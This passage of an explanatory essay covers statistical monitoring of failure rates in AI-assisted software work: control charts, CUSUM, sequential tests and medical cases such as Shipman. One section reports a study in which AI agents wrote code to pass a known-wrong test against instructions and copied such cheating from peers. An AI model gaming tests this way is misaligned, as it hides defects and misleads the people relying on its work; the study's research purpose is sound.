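| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Exposure probably explains much of the raw association, since a mine where people work more hours has more accidents of every kind. Adjusting for hours may go too far, because hours worked also drive the number of lesser events. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) treats the two columns as upper and lower bounds. Exposure doesn't explain all of the association, because mines averaged 3.62 lost-time injuries per 200,000 hours worked in the year before a death, against 1.70 at other times.

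The near misses in these data were serious events, such as roof falls, fires and explosions, that US mines must report even if nobody is hurt. Their causes differed from the causes of deaths. Moore and colleagues report that roof falls made up 73% of near misses but 9% of deaths, while powered haulage (vehicles and conveyors) caused 29% of deaths but 0.4% of near misses. A near miss may predict a death mainly because it happens at a badly run mine. If so, preventing roof falls would not prevent many of the deaths.

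Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020), using 15 years of monthly records from ten construction and energy companies. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. They found that 96–98% of its variation was random and that it had no discernible association with deaths. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place.

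The paper's finding about noise is convincing, but it weakens the finding about deaths. If monthly changes in the injury rate are almost all due to chance, the rate will show little association with anything, even where the underlying risks are linked. The paper also doesn't report how many deaths the ten companies had, so it is hard to tell whether the study could have detected a moderate link.

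In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major US airlines from 1990 to early 1996. Airlines with more non-fatal incidents and accidents had a slightly *lower* risk of passenger death, with a correlation of −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. But the largest established carriers had only 15 fatal accidents between 1987 and 1996, and Barnett and Wang found that chance could explain the differences in death risk between them, so these correlations can't tell us much. Their comparison over time is stronger evidence against the pyramid. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled while the risk of death fell by two-thirds. Better reporting might explain some of the increase, but even then the count of reported incidents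 was a poor guide to danger.

The evidence gives some support for counting fairly serious events, such as disabling injuries, and much less for counting trivial ones. For the company in the example, counting failures that need repair therefore seems better than counting failed tests, even though it means waiting 21 weeks instead of two.

AI tools may change the relation between minor and serious events, a difficulty the mining data can't address. A tool could reduce typing mistakes and broken builds while producing more changes that pass every test but don't do what the business needs. There would then be fewer failed tests but more severe outages. The company can check whether teams with more reverts per change also have more severe outages per change, separately for AI-assisted and other work. With about two severe outages a week company-wide, it would need years of records to detect a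 link unless the link was strong.

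## Control charts for failure counts

The sample-size calculation gave 21 weeks for a company that compares its failure rates once, at the end. Most companies would rather look every week and learn of a rise while it is happening. Control charts are made for this, with limits wide enough that weekly checks over several years produce few false alarms. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the telephone manufacturer Western Electric, drew the first one in 1924.

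### Common and special causes

Shewhart started from the fact that a process varies even when nothing about it has changed. This ordinary scatter, called common-cause variation, comes from many small influences that nobody can usefully separate, such as how tricky the week's code changes were and how tired their reviewers were. Special-cause variation is a departure from that scatter with a specific cause, such as a broken test server that let faulty code through.

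Ordinary scatter and a specific fault call for different responses. If 49 failures in a week is ordinary scatter around an average of 40, searching for what went wrong that week will waste time and may lead to a new rule that solves nothing. To bring the average down, the company has to change its usual process, for instance by testing more. If a broken test server caused the extra failures, the company only has to repair the server.

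A rise caused by AI starts as a special cause and then turns into a common one. When the company adopts the tool, its average rises from 40 failures a week to 44. A year later, 44 is the average of a stable process. A chart that began after adoption would show that process "in statistical control", which means only that it is predictable, and it may still produce more failures than it did before adoption.

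### Building the chart

The company first needs a baseline period, ideally before it adopted AI, that shows how the process normally behaves. Twenty-five weeks is a common choice. In the running example, that gives 50,000 changes and about 1,000 failures. The company can leave out a week with a documented special cause, but if it drops weeks just because they look high, the limits will be too narrow.

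The centre line is the average failure rate over the baseline, p̄, which is 2%. The control limits lie three standard deviations on either side, where *n* is the number of changes in the week:

p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄ × (1 − p̄) ÷ n) = 0.02 ± 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 2,000) = 0.02 ± 0.0094

The limits are therefore 1.06% and 2.94%, or about 21 and 59 failures. A week with 21 or fewer failures, or 59 or more, is a signal to look for a special cause. Shewhart chose three standard deviations as a practical compromise between missing real changes and investigating false alarms.

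The limits depend on *n*, so they vary with the volume of work. In a holiday week with 1,000 changes, the upper limit is 3.33%. Thirty failures that week would be a rate of 3.0%, which is below the limit, but the same rate would be a signal in a week of 2,000 changes.

Many charts also use run rules, which detect patterns among points inside the limits. A typical rule signals when eight points in a row fall on the same side of the centre line. Another signals when two out of three consecutive points lie more than two standard deviations from the centre line, both on the same side.

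Once the company has set the limits, it should keep them fixed until it has reason to think the process has changed. If it recalculates them every month from the latest data, the centre line will drift up to 44 along with the failures, and the chart will never show the rise.

The baseline is an estimate, and twenty-five weeks of data estimate the average only to within about 2.5 failures a week. If the company's baseline came out at 42.5 instead of 40, it would need 62 failures for a signal instead of 59, which would triple the average time to detect a rise to 44.

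### How long a signal takes

The average run length is the average time until a chart signals. If each week independently has probability *q* of producing a signal, the average run length is 1/*q* weeks. The table gives the results for the running example, first with the control limits alone and then with an added rule that eight weeks in a row above the centre line count as a signal.

| Failure rate of AI-assisted changes | Expected failures a week | Chance of crossing a limit each week | Average weeks to a signal | With the run rule |
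|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% (no rise) | 40 | 0.33% | 300 | 230 |
| 2.4% | 44 | 1.7% | 60 | 31 |
| 3.0% | 50 | 11% | 9 | 6 |
| 4.0% | 60 | 57% | 2 | 2 |

Every signal in the first row is a false alarm, and the company would get one about every six years. If AI-assisted changes start failing twice as often, the chart will probably show it within two weeks. A rise to 2.4% takes 60 weeks to detect on average, by which time the company has had about 240 extra failures.

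The wait for a signal also varies widely. Half of the time the signal would come within 41 weeks, but there is a 42% chance of no signal in the first year and a 5% chance of no signal for more than three years. So a year without a signal is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

The run rule halves the wait but modestly increases false alarms, and adding more rules increases them further. The four rules that Western Electric published in 1956, which include versions of the two above, give a false alarm about every 92 points when the process is stable and the data are bell-shaped.

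Labeling AI-assisted changes also helps, because the company can then chart them separately, without unaffected changes diluting the rise. If it charts only its 1,000 AI-assisted changes a week against the old rate of 2%, the upper limit is 34 failures and the average wait falls from 60 weeks to 34 weeks, even without run rules. A second chart of the other changes would show whether they got worse at the same time.

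The basic weakness of a Shewhart chart is that it tests each week's count separately. A week with 50 failures contributes nothing to a signal the following week unless a run rule applies. CUSUM charts add up small deviations from week to week, so they suit a rise of this size better.

### Choosing between p-, u- and g-charts

The chart above is a p-chart, where *p* stands for proportion. It is used when each change either fails or doesn't. Other kinds of counts need different formulas.

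| Chart | What it plots | Control limits | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-chart | Share of changes that failed | p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄ × (1 − p̄) ÷ n) | Each change can fail only once |
| u-chart | Failures per unit of exposure | ū ± 3 × √(ū ÷ n) | One unit can have several failures |
| g-chart | Changes between one failure and the next | ḡ + 3 × √(ḡ × (ḡ + 1)) | Failures are rare |

In each formula, the letter with a bar is the baseline average. Suppose customers report 60 defects in a typical week of 2,000 changes, and a single change sometimes causes several defects. A u-chart of defects per change has a centre line of 0.03 and an upper limit of 0.03 + 3 × √(0.03 ÷ 2,000) = 0.0416, or about 83 defects a week. Hours of operation or customer visits work equally well as the measure of exposure.

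The g-chart is for events so rare that most weeks have none, and hospitals use it for uncommon infections. Suppose the payments system goes down once in every 10,000 changes, or about every five weeks. A weekly chart would show mostly zeros. A g-chart plots the number of changes since the last outage, which averages about 10,000 and has an upper limit of about 40,000. If the company makes 40,000 changes without an outage, something has probably improved.

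The chart is much worse at showing deterioration. The lower limit would be below zero, so no single gap between outages can be short enough to cross it. If outages became twice as common, the average gap would fall to 5,000 changes, but 39% of gaps were already shorter than that at the old rate. The company could watch for eight gaps in a row shorter than the old median of about 6,900 changes. At the doubled rate, that signal would take an average of 36 outages, or 90 weeks, to appear.

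### When failures come in clusters

All of these formulas assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Real failures cluster, so counts often vary more than they would if failures were independent, which is called overdispersion.

AI is another reason to expect it. Human-written changes come from many people with different habits, while AI-assisted changes may all involve the same version of the same model. If an update makes the model prone to a new kind of mistake, that mistake starts appearing across the whole company on the same day.

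Even a small correlation between outcomes can cause many more false alarms. If *m* changes share a source and the correlation between any two of their outcomes is ρ, the variance of their failure count is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ. For 1,000 AI-assisted changes and a correlation of only 0.002, this factor is about three, and the variance of the company's weekly total doubles. A correlation of this size would arise if the model's underlying failure rate varied from week to week, typically between about 1.4% and 2.6%. With limits at 21 and 59, the chart would then give a false alarm about twice a year instead of once in six years.

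*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) suggests that AI agents can also pick up bad habits from one another. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy specific tests, and agents could report the problem instead. The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 positions each. Every agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated.

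Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of other agents. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents planted in the network stayed silent, but reached only 12% when those honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates how much agents influenced each other. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. If the 2% includes those submissions, part of the gap comes from the difference between the problems, not from neighbours. A smaller experiment that controlled what agents saw gives clearer evidence of copying. When the record of teammates' work included one cheat marked as accepted, cheating rose from 44% to 96% for the model used in the networks, and from 17% to 58% for a related model. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast,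 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Cheating on a test does not itself count as a failure here, but code written to satisfy a wrong test may well fail later. The tasks were also artificial, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Still, a company's code repository resembles the shared record in these experiments, because agents read other agents' accepted work. If agents copy one another, 256 agents amount to far fewer than 256 independent trials, and failures will arrive in bursts. Starting agents afresh may limit this. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

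To check for overdispersion, the company can measure each baseline week's distance from the centre line in standard deviations, square it, and average the results. If failures are independent, the average should be about 1. An average of 2 means the counts have twice the expected variance.

The usual correction, from the statistician David Laney, measures how much those standardised distances typically differ from one week to the next and multiplies the width of the limits by that figure. In the example, doubling the variance multiplies the width by √2, so the limits become about 13 and 67. An alternative is to add a fixed amount of week-to-week variance to the formula. This is preferable when volumes differ widely, because it keeps the limits from shrinking to almost nothing when the number of changes is very large.

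Wider limits prevent false alarms but also make a real rise harder to see. The before-and-after comparison that needed 40 weeks of data in each period would need 80 if the variance doubled. The correction can also hide the failures the company wants to detect. If the baseline includes two bad model updates, they will widen the limits enough that a third will not trigger an alarm. It is better to remove the clustering where possible, by counting five services broken by one release as one failure, or by marking on the chart when each model version came into use.

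### Comparing teams and watching many charts

Weekly p-charts for each team are an unreliable way to find out which teams have a problem when failure counts are low, because the three-standard-deviation rule gives too many false alarms. Suppose the company has 40 teams that each make about 50 changes a week and expect one failure. Four failures would put a team over the limit, which happens by chance in 1.8% of weeks. Across 40 teams, that is about five false alarms every seven weeks.

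A funnel plot compares the teams over a longer period instead. It puts each team's number of changes on the horizontal axis and its failure rate on the vertical one, with limits from the p-chart formula. The limits are wide for teams with few changes and narrow for teams with many, which gives the plot its funnel shape. Suppose that over a quarter one team had 5 failures in 100 changes and another had 64 in 2,000. A ranking by failure rate would put the first team last, at 5.0% against 3.2%. On the funnel plot, the first team is below its upper limit of 6.2%, and the second is above its upper limit of 2.9%.

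Funnel plots can also show a modest rise shared by many teams. If 20 teams use AI heavily and their failure rate is 2.4%, hardly any will cross a limit in a given quarter. But about 14 of the 20 should be above the centre line, when chance alone would put eight or nine there. That would justify looking further, but it would not show that AI was responsible.

False alarms increase with the number of charts. If the company tracks five outcomes for each of its 40 teams, it has 200 charts. Even if every chart has the textbook false-alarm rate of 0.27%, at least one will signal in 42% of weeks when nothing has changed, and people will soon learn to ignore the charts.

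The company could widen the limits on all 200 charts to about 4.35 standard deviations, so that the charts together gave as few false alarms as one chart normally does. With limits that wide, a chart of the whole company's failures would take an average of 47 years to detect the rise from 40 to 44. A milder approach accepts a few false signals but controls the share of signals that are false, called the false discovery rate.

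A simpler solution is to choose one or two main charts in advance, act on their signals, and use the rest only for clues about where to look. If a team's chart signals, the company can wait for new data before drawing conclusions, since a false alarm is unlikely to repeat.

### The outages of November 12–17

People who follow the news are watching thousands of organisations without control limits for judging how many failures are ordinary. In November 2026, many concluded that an unusual number of systems were failing. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the organisations' explanations, and *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (Halldale, 2026) contains the aviation agency's fuller account.

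| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network update, exposed by heavy load |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A flood of data from two sites; a contractor was installing a router at one of them |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| November 16 | United Airlines | A system outage, not explained further |
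| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency | Scheduled maintenance; Clayton, the intelligence director, blamed security patching |
| November 17 | Marriott | A technical problem with sign-ins |

Several of these outages followed system changes, but the changes have little else in common. The companies and the government said they had no evidence of a link.

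Microsoft also denied that its outage stemmed from "AI / agents", Grantham-Philips and colleagues report. The company had begun deploying the defective update in July but did not say what it was for. Its denial leaves unclear whether anyone used AI to write or test the update. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they focused on servers with fewer processor cores, where the problem was milder. The usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly remove one that was several months old.

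Even choosing a date for this failure on a chart is difficult. Microsoft rerouted traffic on November 11, according to Bloomberg's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026), and the outage began around noon the next day, according to Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*. But the faulty change had been released months earlier. A company that wants to know whether its changes are getting worse should count each failure in the week when the change that caused it was released. Recent weeks will then always look too good, because some of their defects have yet to surface. Counting only the failures that appear within, say, four weeks of release gives each week's changes the same amount of time to fail, but it would miss this outage.

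Sellers (2026) tried to work out the odds of such a cluster in a personal blog post, *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*. Sellers counted significant disruptions at nationally important institutions and counted each underlying fault once. These rules are sensible, but Sellers wrote them after the outages. The post lists eight disruptions for November 12–17, then adds Amazon Web Services to make nine when it compares them with earlier months. It lists seven for the roughly 90 days before, with no more than two in any six days.

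Seven outages in 90 days is an average of about 0.47 per six days. If outages were independent and that rate were right, the chance of eight or more in a given six days would be about one in 27 million. Counting the ninth outage, the chance would be nearly twenty times smaller.

The calculation fails because the outages determined what to count. The six days begin with Microsoft's outage because that is when people began to notice, and the category is broad enough to include trouble with a hotel chain's sign-in page. The earlier months are probably undercounted as well, because a search finds only what somebody reported, and once outages were a story, journalists had reason to cover ones they would have ignored in August. If the rules are loose enough, almost any event can be counted as part of a cluster. PBS News' *Could everything be broken?* (2026) mentions a cruise ship that overturned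 after a tanker hit it, drones over an air base and a bomb near an ethanol plant.

Downdetector's figures are a better guide, because they don't depend on which outages made the news. Downdetector defines a large outage as more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day. Gioino reports that there is a little more than one a week on average, and that there were four in the week of the cluster. If the average is 1.2 and outages are independent, four or more should occur in about 3% of weeks, or nearly two weeks a year. At least three weeks in the past year reached four, and two of those, Christmas week and one in June, had more. This is slightly more clustering than chance would produce, which is consistent with mild overdispersion. The total for the past 30 days was typical, because October had been quiet.

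So changing the definition moves the odds of the cluster from one in 27 million to about one in 30. Downdetector's measure also misses some outages, such as those on the National Security Agency's classified network, which has no public users to report them. Anyone who still suspected a real rise could have settled on one definition on November 18 and used it to count new outages from then on.

Longer records suggest that each site is having fewer outages, although they end too early to cover November. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked data-centre operators in April and May whether they had had an impactful outage in the past three years. Of 715 respondents, 47% said yes, down from 50% in 2025 and 74% in 2020. Chance could explain the latest fall, but not six falls in a row. Part of the improvement comes from the sample, which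 contains more large and new data centres each year.

This is weak evidence about AI. The survey question covered the past three years, so a recent rise would change the answers slowly. The outages were also mostly of another kind, with 56% of operators who gave a cause for their most recent impactful outage naming power. In addition, the survey result is the share of operators with an outage, not the number of outages. Uptime Institute's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (2026) reports that the number is still growing, while the rate per data centre and per megawatt of capacity has steadily declined.

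## Charts that add up small deviations

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of excess failures. When failures rise from 40 a week to 44, it takes about 17 weeks on average to detect the change, compared with 60 for a Shewhart chart, and it gives slightly fewer false alarms. The British statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for use in factories, and hospitals adopted it decades later. Past hospital cases include a serial killer whom such a chart might have exposed years earlier and a nurse who went to prison partly because of bad statistics.

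### How the running total works

Each week the company subtracts a fixed reference value, *k*, from the number of failures, *x*, and adds the result to the total, *S*. If the total would fall below zero, the company sets it to zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The chart signals when the total crosses a threshold, *h*. The reference value lies between the old average, μ₀, and the raised average that the company wants to detect, μ₁. NHS England's *Annex 4*, the technical guide to a CUSUM system for maternity units, gives the formula for counts:

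k = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ (ln μ₁ − ln μ₀) = (44 − 40) ÷ (ln 44 − ln 40) = 41.97

While failures average 40 a week, the total loses about two a week and keeps returning to zero. Once they average 44, it gains about two a week and climbs until it crosses the threshold. Here are six invented weeks, with the reference value rounded to 42:

| Week | Failures | Failures minus 42 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
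| 1 | 45 | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 37 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 48 | +6 | 6 |
| 4 | 44 | +2 | 8 |
| 5 | 41 | −1 | 7 |
| 6 | 50 | +8 | 15 |

None of these weeks comes near the Shewhart limit of 59, but the total is already 15. Without the floor at zero, a good year would make the total negative, and a later rise would have to offset that before the chart could signal.

The total also roughly dates the start of a rise to the week after it was last zero, which is week 3 in the table. If the chart later signals, the company can look for a possible cause around then, such as a new version of the AI model. When the number of changes varies from week to week, the company subtracts 2.1% of each week's changes instead of a fixed 42.

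### Checking the 17 weeks

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. The statistician David Siegmund derived an approximation for the average run length:

average weeks to a signal ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the average weekly change in the total, in standard deviations of the weekly count. The term *b* is the threshold, in the same units, plus 1.166 to correct for the total moving in jumps. The standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average count.

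With a threshold of 37 and 40 failures a week, the standard deviation is 6.32, Δ is −1.97 ÷ 6.32 = −0.31, and *b* is 7.02. The formula gives a false alarm about every 380 weeks. At 44 failures a week, Δ is +0.31 and *b* is 6.75, and the formula gives 17 weeks until an alarm.

| Expected failures a week | Average weeks to a signal, Shewhart limits | Average weeks to a signal, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
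| 40 (no rise) | 300 | 380 |
| 44 | 60 | 17 |
| 50 | 9 | 5 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The company would have had about 70 extra failures by the time of the signal, instead of 240. The Shewhart chart detects a jump to 60 slightly faster, so many organisations run both. If the company can label its AI-assisted changes and chart only the failures they cause, a CUSUM detects a rise from 20 failures a week to 24 in about 10 weeks.

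A CUSUM also adds up errors in the baseline, which can cause false alarms. Suppose a company estimates an average of 40 a week when the true average is 41.25, a typical error after 25 weeks of data. The chart would then give a false alarm about every 90 weeks, with no change in the work. A company that wants to detect a rise of four a week therefore needs well over six months of baseline data.

Clustered failures cause a similar problem. If the variance is double what independent failures would produce, the threshold of 37 gives a false alarm about every 70 weeks. Raising the threshold to 65 restores the old interval between false alarms but lengthens detection from 17 weeks to 27. By then the supplier may have replaced the AI model more than once, and the version that caused the rise may no longer be in use.

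An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) works about as well as the CUSUM for a rise of this size. Each week the company adds, say, 10% of the new count to 90% of the previous average, so a week with 50 failures moves an average of 40 up to 41. With that weighting, an upper limit of about 43.6 gives roughly the same false-alarm rate as the CUSUM. The plotted value is easier to explain to managers because it estimates the current number of failures a week. But unlike the CUSUM, it has no floor, so after a period with few failures it starts lower and takes longer to respond to a rise.

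### Allowing for risk

These charts treat every change as equally likely to fail. If a company starts giving its AI agents riskier work, failures will rise even if the agents do that work as well as engineers did. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) solves the same problem in monitoring surgeons, whose patients' risk of dying varies greatly.

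The method starts from an expected chance of failure, *p*, for each change, estimated from past records. The odds of failure are p ÷ (1 − p). Suppose the company wants to detect a rise that multiplies these odds by *R*. The chance of failure would then be Rp ÷ (1 − p + Rp). Dividing the probability of the actual outcome under the raised odds by its probability under the old odds gives the likelihood ratio:

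- if the change fails: R ÷ (1 − p + Rp)
- if it works: 1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp)

The ratios for independent changes multiply, so their logarithms add. Each change's score is the logarithm of its ratio, and the CUSUM adds up these scores with the same floor at zero. If all changes have the same risk, dividing the scores by ln R gives back the simple chart of failures minus a reference value.

The next table uses R = 1.2, which is about the rise from 2% to 2.4%.

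| Change | Expected chance of failure | Score if it fails | Score if it works | Successes that cancel one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a help page | 0.5% | +0.181 | −0.0010 | 181 |
| Altering the payments system | 10% | +0.163 | −0.0198 | 8.2 |

At the old rate, payments changes produce nine successes for each failure. Only 8.2 successes are needed to cancel a failure, so the total falls. If the odds of failure rise by a fifth, there are only 7.5 successes per failure and the total rises. The same happens with the help pages, which have 199 successes per failure at the old rate and about 166 at the raised rate.

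Steiner and colleagues cite a 1986 proof that no other scoring method with the same false-alarm interval detects the chosen rise sooner, on average, than these likelihood scores. They compared the scores with the simpler method of adding up observed minus expected deaths. Both charts gave a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients. When the odds of death doubled, the chart using likelihood scores took an average of 215 patients to signal, and the simpler chart took 485.

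They tried the chart on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre from 1992 to 1998. They fitted the risk model to the first two years of data, and estimated risks ranged from 2.5% for the lowest-risk patients to 86% for the highest-risk. Trainee surgeons had a death rate of 2.5%, against 6.6% overall, and an unadjusted CUSUM signalled in 1995 that they were doing unusually well. The adjusted chart gave no such signal, because the trainees had been given easier patients. The unadjusted chart also signalled a problem with one experienced surgeon in late 1994, but that signal disappeared after adjustment.

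Even the adjusted comparison favoured the trainees somewhat, because when an operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the hospital recorded the case as the senior surgeon's. Software teams can easily do the same thing. If an agent gets stuck and an engineer finishes the change, recording it as the engineer's work makes the agent look safer and the engineer look worse.

People can also game the risk estimate. The surgeons' risk score left out the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries because surgeons judge this themselves and could exaggerate it until their results always looked better than expected. For the same reason, a company would do better to estimate a change's risk from the system it touches than from the developer's opinion of how hard it was.

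### Why weekly significance tests go wrong

If a company runs an ordinary significance test every Monday instead of using these charts, its overall chance of a false alarm rises above 5%, because that rate applies to a single test. Each week, the measured gap may exceed 1.96 standard errors by chance, and a company that stops at the first significant result won't find out whether the gap would have shrunk again.

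Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that testing a medical trial's accumulating data ten times at the 5% level raises the chance of a false positive to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Testing at the 1.07% level each time brings it back to 5%. Weekly tests at the 5% level over the 21 weeks that the fixed comparison needs would raise it to about 25%, and with no limit on the number of tests, a false positive is eventually certain.

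Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed for munitions factories in the Second World War, lets the tester check the results after every observation. It multiplies the same likelihood ratios as the risk-adjusted CUSUM, but without the floor. The tester concludes that the rate has risen if the product goes above an upper threshold, or that it hasn't if the product falls below a lower one. Otherwise the test continues. Wald showed that if nothing has changed, the chance that the ratio *ever* exceeds 20 is at most 5%, according to the teaching notes *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*.

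Wald's test usually needs less data than a fixed-sample test. Suppose the company knows its old failure rate is 2% and makes 1,000 AI-assisted changes a week. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, a fixed one-sided test for a rise to 2.4% takes eight weeks. Wald's test, with thresholds of 16 and 0.21, takes about five weeks on average if the rate has risen and under four if it hasn't.

Wald's test suits a one-time decision, such as whether to keep a new tool after a trial. It is less suited to permanent monitoring, because a tool can work well for a year and then get worse after an update. In effect, a CUSUM restarts Wald's test each time the total returns to zero.

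In both methods somebody has to choose in advance how large a rise to look for. A CUSUM set to detect a doubling would subtract about 58 a week instead of 42 and would hardly respond to 44 failures. The maximised version of Wald's test, MaxSPRT, instead uses whichever size of rise best fits the data so far. For *c* failures when *e* were expected, the logarithm of the ratio is:

c × ln(c ÷ e) − (c − e), if c is greater than e

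After ten weeks with 440 failures instead of 400, this comes to 1.94, so the data are about seven times as probable under the best-fitting rise as under the old rate. Choosing the best fit inflates the ratio, so the test needs a higher threshold. Statisticians calculate that threshold for a planned maximum length of monitoring.

Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed MaxSPRT for the Vaccine Safety Datalink, in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health-care organisations monitor vaccines week by week. One finding from this monitoring closely resembles the problem with AI. Toddlers often have seizures when they run a fever, so no single seizure after a vaccination looks suspicious. By early 2008 the monitoring had found about twice as many seizures after a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine as after separate injections, or about one extra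 seizure for every 2,300 doses.

Companies that run experiments on websites are also tempted to stop early, since they can watch the results arrive. Many now use "always-valid" tests, which keep their false-alarm rate no matter how often anyone checks the results. One kind averages the likelihood ratio over a range of possible effects, which preserves Wald's guarantee. Fellows (2017), in *Analysis of Large Scale Web Experiments Using Sequences of Estimators*, extended this method to measures that include the difference between two proportions, so a company can use it to compare two failure rates.

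An always-valid comparison, which can be checked at any time, has less power than a single test at the end. By a rough calculation for the running example, it needs about 35 weeks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between AI-assisted and other changes, while the single test needs 21. About half the time, though, it would detect the difference within 20 weeks.

### Bristol and Shipman

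Two British scandals led statisticians to ask how much earlier such methods would have raised an alarm. In the first, babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary died after heart surgery more often than babies at other English hospitals. Spiegelhalter (1999), in *An initial synthesis of statistical sources*, compiled the figures for 1984 to 1995 for a public inquiry. The inquiry concluded that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies died there after open-heart surgery than would have died at a typical unit.

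*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to the Bristol records. With reasonable thresholds, the test could have given an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart surgery came out, probably before many of those deaths. The register supplied the expected death rate, without which Bristol's own records could not show that its results were unusually poor.

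The second case was Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester who killed patients with injections of diamorphine over more than two decades. An inquiry identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones. Each death looked ordinary because most of the victims were elderly and Shipman signed the death certificates. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a comparison with certificates signed by other local doctors found 224 more deaths than expected among his patients aged 65 or over.

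Estimates of when a chart would have flagged Shipman differ by more than a decade. Spiegelhalter and Best put it at the end of 1985, nearly 13 years before his arrest. A witness at the Thirlwall Inquiry, which examined baby deaths at an English hospital, put it at around 18 months before anyone raised concerns. The 2003 analysis gives 1985 or 1997, depending on the data and the comparison group.

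The early date assumes a chart comparing deaths at home or in the surgery with local doctors' figures. Researchers assembled these data only after they knew whom to investigate. The later estimates are closer to what a real monitoring system would have achieved. Nobody was compiling death rates by doctor, and usable routine data began in 1993.

An early alarm is also of little use if hundreds of innocent doctors set it off. Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, tested this on 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors, even after adjusting for patients' ages, so the researchers widened the limits to allow for differences between patients that they couldn't measure. Shipman was among the 33 doctors who crossed the threshold when the chart was set to detect a rise of two standard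 deviations, and among the 12 who crossed it when the chart was set to detect a rise of four.

If the same proportions held for the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, the charts would signal for about 880 of them at the first setting and 320 at the second.

Following up these signals takes work. Five of the 11 other doctors flagged at the stricter setting practised in West Sussex. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) describes the follow-up there. Two experienced doctors each reviewed the notes of 153 patients who had died. They found no evidence of poor care, although in 39 cases the notes had too little detail for either to say whether they would have signed the death certificate. The investigation cost several thousand pounds.

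The most likely explanation was that the five doctors had many nursing-home residents among their patients, a factor the risk adjustment had left out. Death rates among these doctors' patients were between 45% and 139% above the local average after adjusting for age and sex, and every difference was statistically significant, so the charts had picked up a real excess of deaths. Billett and colleagues add that the nursing-home explanation doesn't settle whether the care was good, since nursing homes can also be badly run.

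At several thousand pounds for five doctors, investigating 320 would cost a few hundred thousand pounds, which is a small sum if it stops a murderer. The greater harm is to the people under suspicion. An organisation looking for failures caused by AI can set a lower threshold, because pulling the records of 150 software changes accuses nobody of a crime.

### A low threshold in maternity care

England's health service has chosen a low threshold for its maternity units. Its Maternity Outcomes Signal System, which began its national rollout in December 2025, uses a CUSUM to detect a doubling in stillbirths and newborn deaths among babies carried to term. A unit that triggers a signal must complete a safety check within eight working days, according to NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025).

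The system has an amber threshold with an average run length of 20 and a red one with 100. The chart has one point a month, so a unit whose death rate never changes should get its first amber signal after about 20 months on average. Across the roughly 120 units in England, chance alone would produce several amber signals a month.

NHS England describes amber as 95% confidence that the increase is real, but the run length doesn't support this. Even a unit that hasn't got worse will eventually cross the threshold. The share of signals that are false depends on how many units have got worse, and if few have, most amber signals will be false.

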